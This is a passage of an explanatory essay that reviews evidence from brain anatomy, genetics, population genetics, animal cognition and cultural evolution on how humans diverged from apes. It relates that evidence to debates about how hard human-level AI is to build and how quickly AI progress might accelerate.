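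This also affects what we can conclude from the time before humans. If an earlier species had built a civilisation and prevented later species from doing the same, its members would be asking these questions instead of us. So it is no surprise that we were first on Earth, but we can still learn from how long clever animals existed before one species built a civilisation. Suppose that five lineages had each been as clever as crows or elephants for 10 million years, and that a lineage took 10 million years on average to produce a technological species after becoming that clever. The chance that none of the five would have done so by now is only 0.7 per cent.

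The numbers are made up, but fossils suggest that some dolphins have had large brains for longer than that. Dolphins have no hands, so they may never have had much chance of building anything. Elephants have trunks and crows have beaks and feet, and both can use tools. If such animals came close to human intelligence, either the remaining step was improbable or it needed something that our ancestors had and theirs lacked.

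## What changed in the brain between apes and humans

No other living species has gone from an apelike mind to a human one, so the best evidence about that step comes from comparing human brains and genes with those of other apes. If humans have a new kind of brain circuit, the step may have needed rare luck. If the human brain is an ape's brain with more neurons and many small adjustments, ordinary selection could have produced it without such luck.

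The most obvious change is size. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres. *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking relative of ours that lived more than three million years ago, had a brain of about 450. *Homo erectus* had around 900, and people today have about 1,350. Nearly all of this growth happened in the second half of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

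### A larger primate brain

In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, so each extra gram of brain adds fewer neurons. Primates largely avoid this. According to the curves in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 13 times as heavy, compared with about 20 times in other mammals.

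Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved four human brains and counted an average of 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. The total is about what the primate curve predicts for a brain of human weight. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human cortex also has the expected volume for the neurons it contains, and concludes that our brain is remarkable among primates only for its total number of neurons.

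That total is less certain than people usually assume. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, gorillas and orangutans have roughly a third as many neurons as we do, so even the low end of that range would be about twice their number. The ape figures are also estimates, because researchers counted only the neurons in the cerebellum and worked out the rest from the primate curve.

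Animals with more neurons than humans challenge the idea that the number of neurons explains human abilities. The African elephant is one such animal, but its extra neurons are in its cerebellum. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the elephant's cortex is twice as large as ours but has only a third as many neurons.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
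|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 30 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Pilot whale | – | 37 billion or about 3 billion, depending on the method |

Pilot whales are a harder case. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, counted cells in small samples under a microscope, scaled up, and estimated that pilot whales have more neocortical neurons than any other mammal studied until then, including humans. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that such studies take too few samples. They tested this on a minke whale, a species for which an earlier study using samples had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They cut the cortex from half of one brain into 148 blocks, dissolved all of them and counted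 the cell nuclei. Doubling the result gave only 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex.

A count from half of one brain can't settle the number for a different species. An old count in fin whales found nearly three times as many neurons per milligram as in the minke whale. But even at that density, a pilot whale would have only about 8 billion cortical neurons, roughly as many as a gorilla. Humans therefore probably have the most cortical neurons, but only about twice as many as the other great apes, which seems small compared with the difference in what the species can do.

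### Signs of reorganisation

Brain size doesn't predict behaviour very well within the human family either. *Homo floresiensis*, a species that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain the size of a chimpanzee's and still made stone tools. It probably descended from larger-brained ancestors, so its brain may have kept improvements that first appeared in theirs.

For a long time, the favourite candidate for such an improvement was a larger prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people use for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats a classic estimate that it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But Mariana Gabi and colleagues, whose study is described in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), found that the region holds about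 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. The first figure is based on surface and the second on neurons, and anatomists also disagree about where the region ends. In 2018, Chad Donahue and colleagues used brain scans to compare its volume. They found that its share of the cortex's grey matter was only about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, but the difference was greater for the white matter beneath it, which consists of connections.

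The clearest change in connections is in the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the frontal and temporal lobes that people use for language. James Rilling and colleagues scanned humans, chimpanzees and macaques in 2008 and found that the branch to the temporal lobe was much larger in humans. However, this change enlarged an existing pathway, and nobody has found a region or type of circuit in the human brain without a counterpart in other apes.

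### What human-specific genes do

We can't tell from anatomy how many mutations it took to enlarge the brain. Several laboratories have tested individual candidates by putting human genes into other animals, or by changing them in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

#### Genes that add neurons

The best-studied of these genes is *ARHGAP11B*. It began about five million years ago as an accidental copy of part of an older gene, and a later change to one letter of its DNA gave its protein a new ending. In 2015, Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put the gene into the brains of mouse embryos. The embryos produced more progenitors, the dividing cells that give rise to neurons, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. When the researchers reversed the one-letter change, the gene no longer increased the number of progenitors.

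In 2018, Nereo Kalebic and colleagues found that the gene ARHGAP11B extended the period in which progenitors make neurons in ferrets, whose brains already have folds, and increased the number of neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. In 2022, Jan Fischer and colleagues found that adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids increased the number of progenitors, while blocking it in human organoids reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level. Lei Xing and colleagues bred mice that carried the gene permanently. As adults, these mice had more cortical neurons and did better on some memory tests.

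The *NOTCH2NL* genes have a similar effect through a different mechanism. In 2018, Ian Fiddes and colleagues deleted them from human stem cells, and the progenitors in the resulting organoids turned into neurons too early. Adding one of the genes to mouse organoids delayed this change. A progenitor that changes later can divide more times first, so it produces more neurons.

*The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes a different main cause. DUF1220 is a short stretch of protein, and humans have far more copies of the DNA that encodes it than any other primate. Many of these copies lie in one part of a chromosome. People missing that part often have small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones. But the *NOTCH2NL* genes are in the same part, so we can't tell from head size which of the two is responsible.

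#### Changes in timing

Some genetic changes affect when a gene is active without changing its protein. HARE5 is a stretch of DNA that switches on a growth gene in the early brain. In 2015, Lomax Boyd, Debra Silver and colleagues gave mice either the human or the chimpanzee version. The human version was more active, and embryos with it had faster-dividing progenitor cells and brains about 12 per cent larger than those with the chimpanzee version. If such effects multiplied, eleven changes of this size would be enough to enlarge a brain from 400 to 1,350 cubic centimetres (1.12<sup>11</sup> ≈ 3.5). But they might not multiply, and an effect seen in mice might be smaller in apes.

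Silvia Benito-Kwiecinski, Madeline Lancaster and colleagues compared human and gorilla brain organoids in 2021. The earliest brain cells multiply quickly until they change shape, and the human cells changed shape a few days later than the gorilla cells. The gene *ZEB2* controls this change. When the researchers switched it on early, human organoids developed more like gorilla ones. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes another difference: one stage of a progenitor's division took 17.5 hours in human organoids and 12.8 in chimpanzee ones. The paper suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have enlarged the brain while keeping the general primate plan. One extra round of division can double the number of progenitors, so fewer than two extra rounds would triple it.

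Human brains also mature slowly after birth. Chimpanzees finish insulating their cortical nerve fibres around sexual maturity, while humans continue into their late twenties. In 2023, Ryohei Iwata and colleagues traced some of the delay to the neurons' metabolism. When they sped it up, human neurons in a dish matured faster. A longer childhood gives experience more time to shape the connections between neurons, which could matter a great deal for an animal that learns from others.

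#### Changes in connections

*SRGAP2C*, another partial copy of an older gene, appeared between two and three million years ago. Its protein blocks the protein that the original gene makes. Cécile Charrier and colleagues found in 2012 that mouse neurons with the human gene grew more dendritic spines, the small bumps where neurons receive signals, and that the spines took longer to mature. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues found that in mice with the gene, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex received more connections from other cortical areas, and that the mice learned more quickly to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

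These experiments show that one mutation can change the number of neurons or how they connect, sometimes with a measurable effect on learning. None of them produced an animal with a new kind of ability, and we don't know how much any of the genes contributed to human thought. Researchers have been wrong about candidate genes before. People need *FOXP2* for normal speech, and the human version differs from the chimpanzee version in two places. In 2002, it looked as if selection had favoured the human version within the last 200,000 years. But Neanderthals turned out to have the same two changes, and a 2018 study of more diverse genomes found no sign of recent selection on the gene.

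### The size of the genetic difference

Humans and chimpanzees share roughly 99 per cent of their DNA in the stretches that can be lined up letter by letter. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced six ape species almost without gaps and found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape's genome can't be lined up one-to-one with another's. Much of the mismatch is repetitive DNA, which changes quickly and often has no known effect on the body, so these percentages don't measure differences in brain design.

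The genes differ much less. Out of 19,244 primate genes, Yoo and colleagues identified six candidates largely restricted to humans. This search missed some partial copies, and the complete genomes also confirmed *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL* as human-specific. The team also found 3,268 regions that had changed unusually fast in our lineage. One lies in *ADCYAP1*, a gene that is less active in the part of the human motor cortex that controls speech. Its activity is similarly reduced in the neurons songbirds use for singing.

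A newer study found roughly half as many fast-changing regions. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) compared eight copies of the human genome with two copies from each of six other ape species, to exclude some of the variation within species. This left 1,596 regions, covering 0.05 per cent of the genome. Some of them act as switches for genes in the developing brain. But chimpanzees have 2,517 fast-changing regions of their own, so rapid genetic change is not unique to the human lineage. Many of the human regions also have high mutation rates, which would make them change quickly even without selection. Luo and colleagues think that only a small fraction of the tens of millions of mutations separating humans from chimpanzees contribute much to human traits.

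### How much selection could have added

Population genetics offers another way to estimate how much of the human brain is new, because selection can make only a limited number of changes in a given time. Six million years at 25 years per generation is 240,000 generations.

In 1957, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated a limit on how fast natural selection can replace gene variants. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old variant have to die early or leave fewer children. Haldane estimated that these losses add up to about 30 times the species' population for a typical replacement, spread over many generations. If a species can sustain losing a tenth of its population this way in each generation, a replacement takes 300 generations. Our ancestors would then have had time for about 800 replacements.

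We can also estimate how much information selection could have added to the genome. Suppose that each couple has four children and selection picks the two that will breed. Choosing half of the candidates provides one bit of information, a single yes-or-no decision. Over 240,000 generations, that comes to 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, about as much as a computer program of several hundred lines. Recording which of three billion DNA letters changed, and what it changed to, takes about 33 bits, so a full list of Haldane's 800 replacements would need only about 3 kilobytes.

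The physicist David MacKay showed in a 2003 textbook that sex can raise the limit enormously. In his model, each of *G* places in the genome has a good and a bad version, and the half of the offspring with the most good versions survive. Without sex, whole genomes compete with one another, and the population gains about one good version per generation. With sex, a child can inherit good versions from both parents, and siblings differ much more in how many they have. Selection can then add up to roughly

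0.3 × √*G*

good versions per generation. With a million places, that is about 300. A population that started with half of the good versions would have nearly all of them after some 2,500 generations, or about 60,000 years.

These limits differ mainly because of how much each death accomplishes. Haldane counted the deaths required for each replacement separately, while in MacKay's model a single death can remove thousands of bad variants at once. MacKay's model overstates how fast selection can work in other ways. It assumes that the good variants are already common, but a new mutation starts in one individual and usually disappears. It also assumes that each place in the genome contributes independently. If a variant is useful only in combination with others, the shuffling that speeds up selection will keep breaking up the combination. Many animals also die by accident, whatever their genes.

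The true limit is therefore probably above Haldane's and well below MacKay's. It covers every improvement selection made in our ancestors, including those for walking upright and resisting disease, so only some of them were to the brain. The limit doesn't apply to mutations that make no difference to survival, because these spread by chance and require no extra deaths. At about 35 per generation, more than eight million of them would have spread in the same period, which is why ape and human genomes can differ in so many places.

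A few hundred useful changes could still have had a large effect, because genes control how a brain grows rather than specifying each connection. Delaying when progenitor cells stop dividing affects billions of neurons at once. Copying a gene can add more than 30 kilobytes of DNA in one mutation, and selection has already tested most of the copy's design. The limit does make it unlikely that selection shaped a large new organ with thousands of parts from nothing.

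### Yudkowsky's argument from the human record

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Yudkowsky uses this history to argue that once engineers can build something like an early human, it shouldn't take them long to reach the modern human level. Human and chimpanzee brains share most of their architecture, and Yudkowsky compares what humans added to "icing on top of the cake". It would be surprising if engineers could build the shared architecture but not the additions. If AI took eighty years to match *Homo erectus*, Yudkowsky would be astonished if it took another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*.

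If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection can't favour B until A is common. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. At that rate, if each mutation had to spread before the next could start, only about 270 could have spread since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Many independent improvements could have spread at the same time, but there was not enough time to build a complex new mechanism in which every part depends on earlier ones.

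Yudkowsky doesn't think size was the main change. If quadrupling the size of an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, evolution would probably have done it sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better mental algorithms had merely let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, their brains should have shrunk to save energy. Their brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that the new algorithms made each additional neuron more valuable.

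Another possible reason for the growth is a better energy supply. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors escaped an energy shortage that limits the brains of other apes, and Herculano-Houzel has proposed that they did it by cooking. Easier access to calories would have made a larger brain worth having even with the old algorithms. Cooking and better algorithms may well have both contributed, in which case we can't infer the quality of the algorithms from the size of the skull.

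Yudkowsky also argues that improvements did not get harder to find as brains became more sophisticated. Brain size rose at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, and mutations with very small benefits would mostly have died out. This shows that the later mutations still helped survival, but not that they made people much cleverer. When rivals compete for mates or status, being slightly cleverer than the others can be a large evolutionary advantage. Yudkowsky accepts that this would inflate the apparent returns, and that selection on the brain probably became stronger over time. The distance from *Homo erectus* to modern humans could therefore be significant even compared with the distance from a mouse to *Australopithecus*, which weakens any argument based on how short the interval was.

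The comparison with cake assumes that engineers will follow the same path as evolution. Yudkowsky allows that they might instead match *Homo erectus* on most problems with specialised methods, as they matched people at chess. They would then lack the base that evolution built on to produce human intelligence. Hanson gives a more general reason for doubt in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argues that most tools work well only after a large community of builders and users has added thousands of small insights to the few key ones. For example, Douglas Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 but never became dramatically more productive than everyone else. If human intelligence is a similar collection of small improvements, engineers may have to find many of them.

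### Few changes and easy changes

The writer Sarah Constantin has asked whether human intelligence is simple. Much of the evidence from brains and genes suggests that the step from apes to humans was simple, since human brain anatomy resembles that of other apes, few genes are specific to humans, and selection had little time to act. This doesn't show that intelligence itself is simple, because a few changes could have produced human intelligence from an ape brain that was already extremely complicated.

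A short list of changes can also be very hard for evolution to find if each change is useless on its own. Fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> of our ancestors and their relatives were born between the split from chimpanzees and the first modern humans, so finding even a dozen specific mutations of that kind would have taken extraordinary luck.

Brain size probably didn't depend on such a combination. The growth took about three million years, and differences in brain size among people today come mostly from many gene variants with tiny effects, the kind of variation selection can act on. Neanderthals and our ancestors separated more than half a million years ago, and both lineages later evolved larger brains. It is harder to say that language or abstract reasoning didn't depend on such a combination, because nobody knows which mutations made them possible or what each did when it first appeared.

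Even a complete list of the useful mutations would give an engineer limited help. Many of them would amount to instructions such as keeping one type of cell dividing for two more days, which are useless without an ape embryo to carry them out. Similarly, a software patch that lists only the lines to change is useless without the original program. Engineers who had a machine that worked much like an ape's brain might get most of the way to a human mind by enlarging it and adjusting a few settings. If their machine worked on other principles, they would need different changes, and they could not work out how many from the number of mutations in our ancestors.

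## Language and culture as causes of the fast human rise

A few modest changes to an ape's brain were apparently enough to produce an animal that farms, writes and does physics. One explanation is that the changes gave humans a new mental faculty, such as grammar. Another is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no one could invent it alone. A third possibility is that apes were never far from human abilities, but there was little selection pressure for those abilities. Which parts of building human-level AI would be hard depends on which explanation is right.

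### Grammar as a single invention

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that language depends on an ability no other animal has. In recent versions of the theory, the core of this ability is an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a set:

Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

Merge can also be applied to its own results. It combines "the" and "apple" into {the, apple}, then combines that with "ate" to make {ate, {the, apple}}. Repeating this gives an unlimited number of sentences, with phrases inside other phrases.

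Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014) argue in *How Could Language Have Evolved?* that Merge explains why language arose so recently and has stayed so stable since. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes a proposal that Merge appeared in Africa about 80,000 years ago, and that people used it for thinking before they connected it to speech. Lieberman (2015) argues in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* that language instead evolved gradually over millions of years, mainly for communication. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2015) reply in *Language* that language is a system for computing hierarchical structures and is distinct from speech. Both sides could be partly right if speech evolved slowly and grammar quickly.

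The claim that Merge came from a single mutation is harder to defend. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, point out that an operation that is simple to describe can still take several biological changes to produce, just as a mechanical counter needs many parts to add one to a number. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, accept that language as a whole evolved in many steps, but see no justification for dividing Merge itself. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* finds that a moderate number of medium-sized improvements is more likely than one mutation with an enormous benefit. Such a mutation is more likely to spread once it occurs, but it is too rare for that advantage to compensate.

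The date is also a problem. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued in 2025 that living human populations began to separate about 135,000 years ago. All of these populations have language, so the capacity for it is probably at least that old. A mutation from 80,000 years ago would have had to spread to every population after they had begun to separate.

Other animals may have part of the ability that Chomsky considers indivisible. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos. They estimated each call's meaning from some 300 features of the situation in which it occurred, then checked whether the meaning of a pair of calls depended on both parts. They found four types of pair for which it did. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other, as "bad" in "bad dancer" describes someone's dancing and not their character. This looks like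 a simple version of {X, Y}. But nobody has shown that bonobos build such pairs into larger structures, and the researchers inferred the meanings from circumstances without testing how listeners understood the calls.

Even if Merge was the decisive change in our ancestors, it would be trivial for an engineer to build. McCarthy's programming language Lisp, from the late 1950s, has a basic operation that joins two items into a pair and can join pairs into larger ones, but this did not give Lisp programs a human command of language. An engineer would still have to give the machine concepts to combine and a grasp of what the combinations mean.

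### Reasoning about relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, propose a broader faculty, the ability to reason systematically about relations between relations. They argue that many animals can learn about relations they perceive, but only humans have this further ability. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think this ability is necessary for the full development of human language, logic, causal reasoning and understanding of other minds, but not sufficient for any of them.

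The main evidence against Penn and colleagues' view comes from matching tests. An animal that sees a pair of identical pictures, AA, has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a pair of different pictures, CD. If it sees two different pictures, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed such tests, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more pictures. Penn's group replies that an animal could succeed by judging how much variety each display contains, without any idea of sameness.

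Entropy is one measure of variety. A display of *n* different pictures has an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, and a display of identical pictures has none. The difference between "all different" and "all the same" is therefore 4 bits with 16 pictures but only 1 bit with two, so an animal that relies on variety should find smaller displays harder. Joël Fagot and colleagues tested this in 2001. When they cut the sample from 16 pictures to two, baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as before on the "same" trials, where the entropy was still zero. People were hardly affected. This is good evidence that the baboons used a different method from the people, though the study had only two baboons and two people.

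In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggests that Penn and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss animals' abilities. He later worked with Anna Smirnova and others on a study of two hooded crows that had learned only to match items that were the same. In 2015, they reported that the crows then matched pairs by relation without any training on that task. Variety within each pair could explain this result too, although the crows would have had to start using it unprompted. If animals can pass these tests without relational reasoning, the tests are also a poor way to show that animals lack it.

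Lupyan's *Taking symbols for granted?* (2008) suggests that the ability to reason about relations might also be a product of language. Gentner and Christie (2008) argue that an inborn capacity for relational reasoning and a language that can express relations strengthen each other. Early results with chimpanzees supported this, because only those with language training passed the matching tests, but the orangutans and the gorilla later passed without it.

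To understand "John loves Mary", a system has to connect John with the role of lover temporarily, while still recognising him as the same John in "Mary loves John". Holyoak and John Hummel built a neural network called LISA that does this through timing. Its units for John fire in step with those for the lover and out of step with those for Mary. Penn and colleagues considered this so hard to build that they doubt the ability could be a by-product of a bigger brain, a discouraging conclusion for engineers. But the difficulty of one design is weak evidence about other designs, and LISA's designers built the solution in by hand instead of letting a large network learn it.

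Penn and colleagues also accept that the faculty evolved mostly through small steps, and that the gap looks so wide partly because the intermediate species are extinct. So even if they are right about living animals, that doesn't show that any of the steps was hard.

### Knowledge that builds up over generations

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to what they learn from others. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it without following all the steps, and grew weaker until they died. Henrich describes a feedback loop in which useful knowledge favored brains that were good at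 learning from others, and people with such brains then accumulated more knowledge.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised in human homes are surrounded by it and absorb very little. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding accepts that individual humans differ from chimpanzees in that they can learn language, tend strongly to learn from others and are cooperative. The biological change may therefore have been mainly in social learning.

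Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this idea on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Everyone did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on all kinds of task. These are the shares of correct responses:

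| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks (space, quantities, causes) | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| – Copying a solution someone has shown | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| – Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| – Following others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The chimpanzees even scored 74 per cent at using a stick to reach a reward, while the children scored 23 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have specialised social skills that let them learn the rest from their culture.

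About half of the social gap comes from the copying tasks, which had only three trials per participant. Without them, the children's average falls to about 68 per cent and the chimpanzees' rises to 48. The children also did better on some tasks about hidden causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may really specialise in understanding unseen causes, including other people's thoughts, which is close to what Penn and colleagues propose. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Adult humans without culture might therefore still be better than chimpanzees at physical problems, even though the scores were equal at these ages.

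Other animals learn socially too. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 sanctuary chimpanzees opened a puzzle box in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to open it. Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. No bee opened their two-step box unaided, but a third of the untrained bees learned to do it from trained ones. Both experiments show that animals can learn from others what they apparently can't work out alone. But people designed the solutions and taught them to the first animals, so we still don't know how often animals build on one another's inventions.

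A small difference in the accuracy of copying could separate humans from such animals. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the chain ends at the first failure. Counting its inventor, the skill will on average reach

1/(1 − *p*)

individuals in a row. That is 10 individuals at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A longer chain gives people more chances to improve the skill before it disappears, so a steady improvement in copying can lead to a sudden increase in knowledge.

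Only one species has accumulated so much culture, which is odd if culture is so useful. Stout and Hecht (2017) discuss Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's explanation, which is that the brain mechanisms needed for social learning are a burden to the animal that has them. The first animal with better mechanisms would bear that burden, but its companions would know little that it couldn't find out alone. The ability might therefore not spread until it was already common.

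AI developers don't have to build up knowledge from nothing, because they train AI on the huge amount that people have already written down. If culture caused most of the fast human rise, the hard part is building a system that can absorb and use this knowledge. Adding to it may be harder, since that took our ancestors many generations and many people.

### The delay before modern behaviour

The archaeological record gives some support to the idea that culture helped cause the fast human rise. People with modern faces lived about 300,000 years ago, but the oldest known shell beads are only about 150,000 years old. The first known cave paintings of animals are a little over 50,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago, after about 96 per cent of our species' existence had passed. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew named this delay the "sapient paradox" in 1996.

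Defenders of a late origin for Merge see the delay as a sign that the brain changed after the rest of the body. They could be partly right. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that braincases reached their present round shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, which suggests that the brain was still evolving. But beads and paintings are a poor guide to when people began to think or talk as we do, since most of what early people made has rotted away.

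A change in the brain is a much worse explanation for farming. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began farming independently within several thousand years of one another, long after their ancestors had separated. The warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age is a more plausible trigger. Science arose too recently for a genetic change to explain it. Vinding infers that early humans had roughly our potential for language and mathematics but no culture that could teach them these skills.

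The most dramatic growth in human abilities therefore happened while brains changed little, if at all. We can't use that growth to judge how hard the human brain was to evolve or would be to build.

### A change in what selection rewarded

Yudkowsky and others have taken the fast human rise as a sign that AI could also improve suddenly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before humans, natural selection hardly favored the ability to design technology or build up knowledge, because a chimpanzee's success depends very little on either. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both, but selection doesn't favor a trait because it would help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. AI developers reward usefulness throughout development, so Christiano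 expects AI's usefulness to grow more steadily.

Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, divides this into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thought roughly 50 per cent likely. The second is whether people will always pursue the simple, powerful changes to their AI systems, which Ngo thought roughly 30 per cent likely.

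Ngo also estimated the probabilities of three possible main reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills. Ngo gave 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't directly favour these skills. Another 40 per cent went to the skills not being very useful until an animal's other abilities are close to human, which fits the arithmetic of copying, and 15 per cent to their being too complex to evolve before then. Ngo had a doubt about Christiano's explanation, because altruism also benefits others while putting the individual at a disadvantage, yet it has evolved many times, often starting among relatives. If a little culture would have been even more useful than altruism, it is strange that it didn't start in the same way.

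Breeding experiments suggest that at least some social skills can change quickly. In 1959, Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes in Siberia for tameness. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2005 that kits from this line were as good as puppies at following human gestures, and better than ordinary foxes, although nobody had selected them for that skill. But following gestures is much simpler than building up knowledge over generations.

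The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that there must have been simple changes, since humans did evolve from apelike ancestors. Shah thinks the goal is what matters. A physicist who has spent years on related mathematics may learn abstract algebra very quickly, but the sudden jump only shows that the physicist had been studying something else. Ngo then clarified that "simple" meant a change that moderate selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, and asked whether monkeys bred for progress towards a technological civilisation would improve steadily or in a sudden burst. Ngo leaned slightly towards a burst, and Shah towards steady progress.

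Engineers can also overlook a simple idea even when they have the right goal. Ngo's example is neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed after Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in *Perceptrons* (1969).

If Christiano is right, the long wait for human abilities is poor evidence that they are hard to build, because selection didn't favour them for most of that time. They evolved quickly once it did, which suggests that they were fairly easy to add to an ape's brain.

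### A new way to pass on learning

Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, explains the fast human rise by comparing learning within a lifetime with evolution. Most of what animals learn is lost when they die, and evolution passes on only changes in genes. Culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

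The calculation assumes that a brain's update is as informative as a generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate, because culture would still be about ten times as fast as selection if it preserved 10,000 times less.

On this account, the human rise was sudden because animals had always learned an enormous amount within their lifetimes, but most of it was lost when they died, until language and culture let humans pass it on. AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, rather than on searching through millions of designs and deleting what each has learned. Pope therefore thinks that the human case is no evidence of how suddenly AI will improve, though AI progress could still speed up for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

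Chimpanzees and many other animals also learn from their mothers and companions, so Pope's account still has to explain why humans began to pass on so much more. Humans may have crossed a threshold in how accurately they copied each other, or a particular invention, such as symbolic language, may have made culture far more productive.

A more serious objection is that human progress sped up again after culture was well established. One reader asked Pope why farming societies became so much more capable than earlier groups of modern humans. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* extends the pattern, from tens of thousands of years of cultural transmission to millennia of farming, centuries of industry and decades of computing. The start of cultural transmission between generations can explain the first speedup, but not each later one.

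Pope could answer that the later jumps made the same channel work better. Farming supported many more people, who could have more ideas, and writing and printing made copying far more reliable. This is plausible, and none of these changes required a new kind of brain. But it means a system of learners can speed up repeatedly for reasons unrelated to evolution's wastefulness, so Pope goes too far in dismissing the human case entirely. It also means a machine equal to one human brain would match only one of the many people who produced science, although engineers can copy a program far more easily than anyone can raise a child.

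## How much of evolution's search an engineer would have to repeat

Even if culture accounts for most of humanity's rise, an engineer still has to build something that can absorb culture as well as a newborn's brain can. Evolution found the instructions for such a brain through an enormous search. DNA carries those instructions, so the size of the genome limits how much information the search can have produced.

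### What fits in the genome

The human genome has about three billion letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each one holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the size of a full wiring diagram. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, so naming the neuron that a connection leads to takes

log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 37 bits

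For 100 trillion connections, that comes to 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes. The genome is some 600,000 times too small to hold this much, and Zador rounds this mismatch, the genome information limit, to six orders of magnitude. Recording how strong each connection is would take still more space.

By common estimates, natural selection preserves only about a tenth of human DNA, which leaves some 75 of the 750 megabytes as instructions for the entire body, including the brain. Selection may have added only a few tens of kilobytes since the split from chimpanzees.

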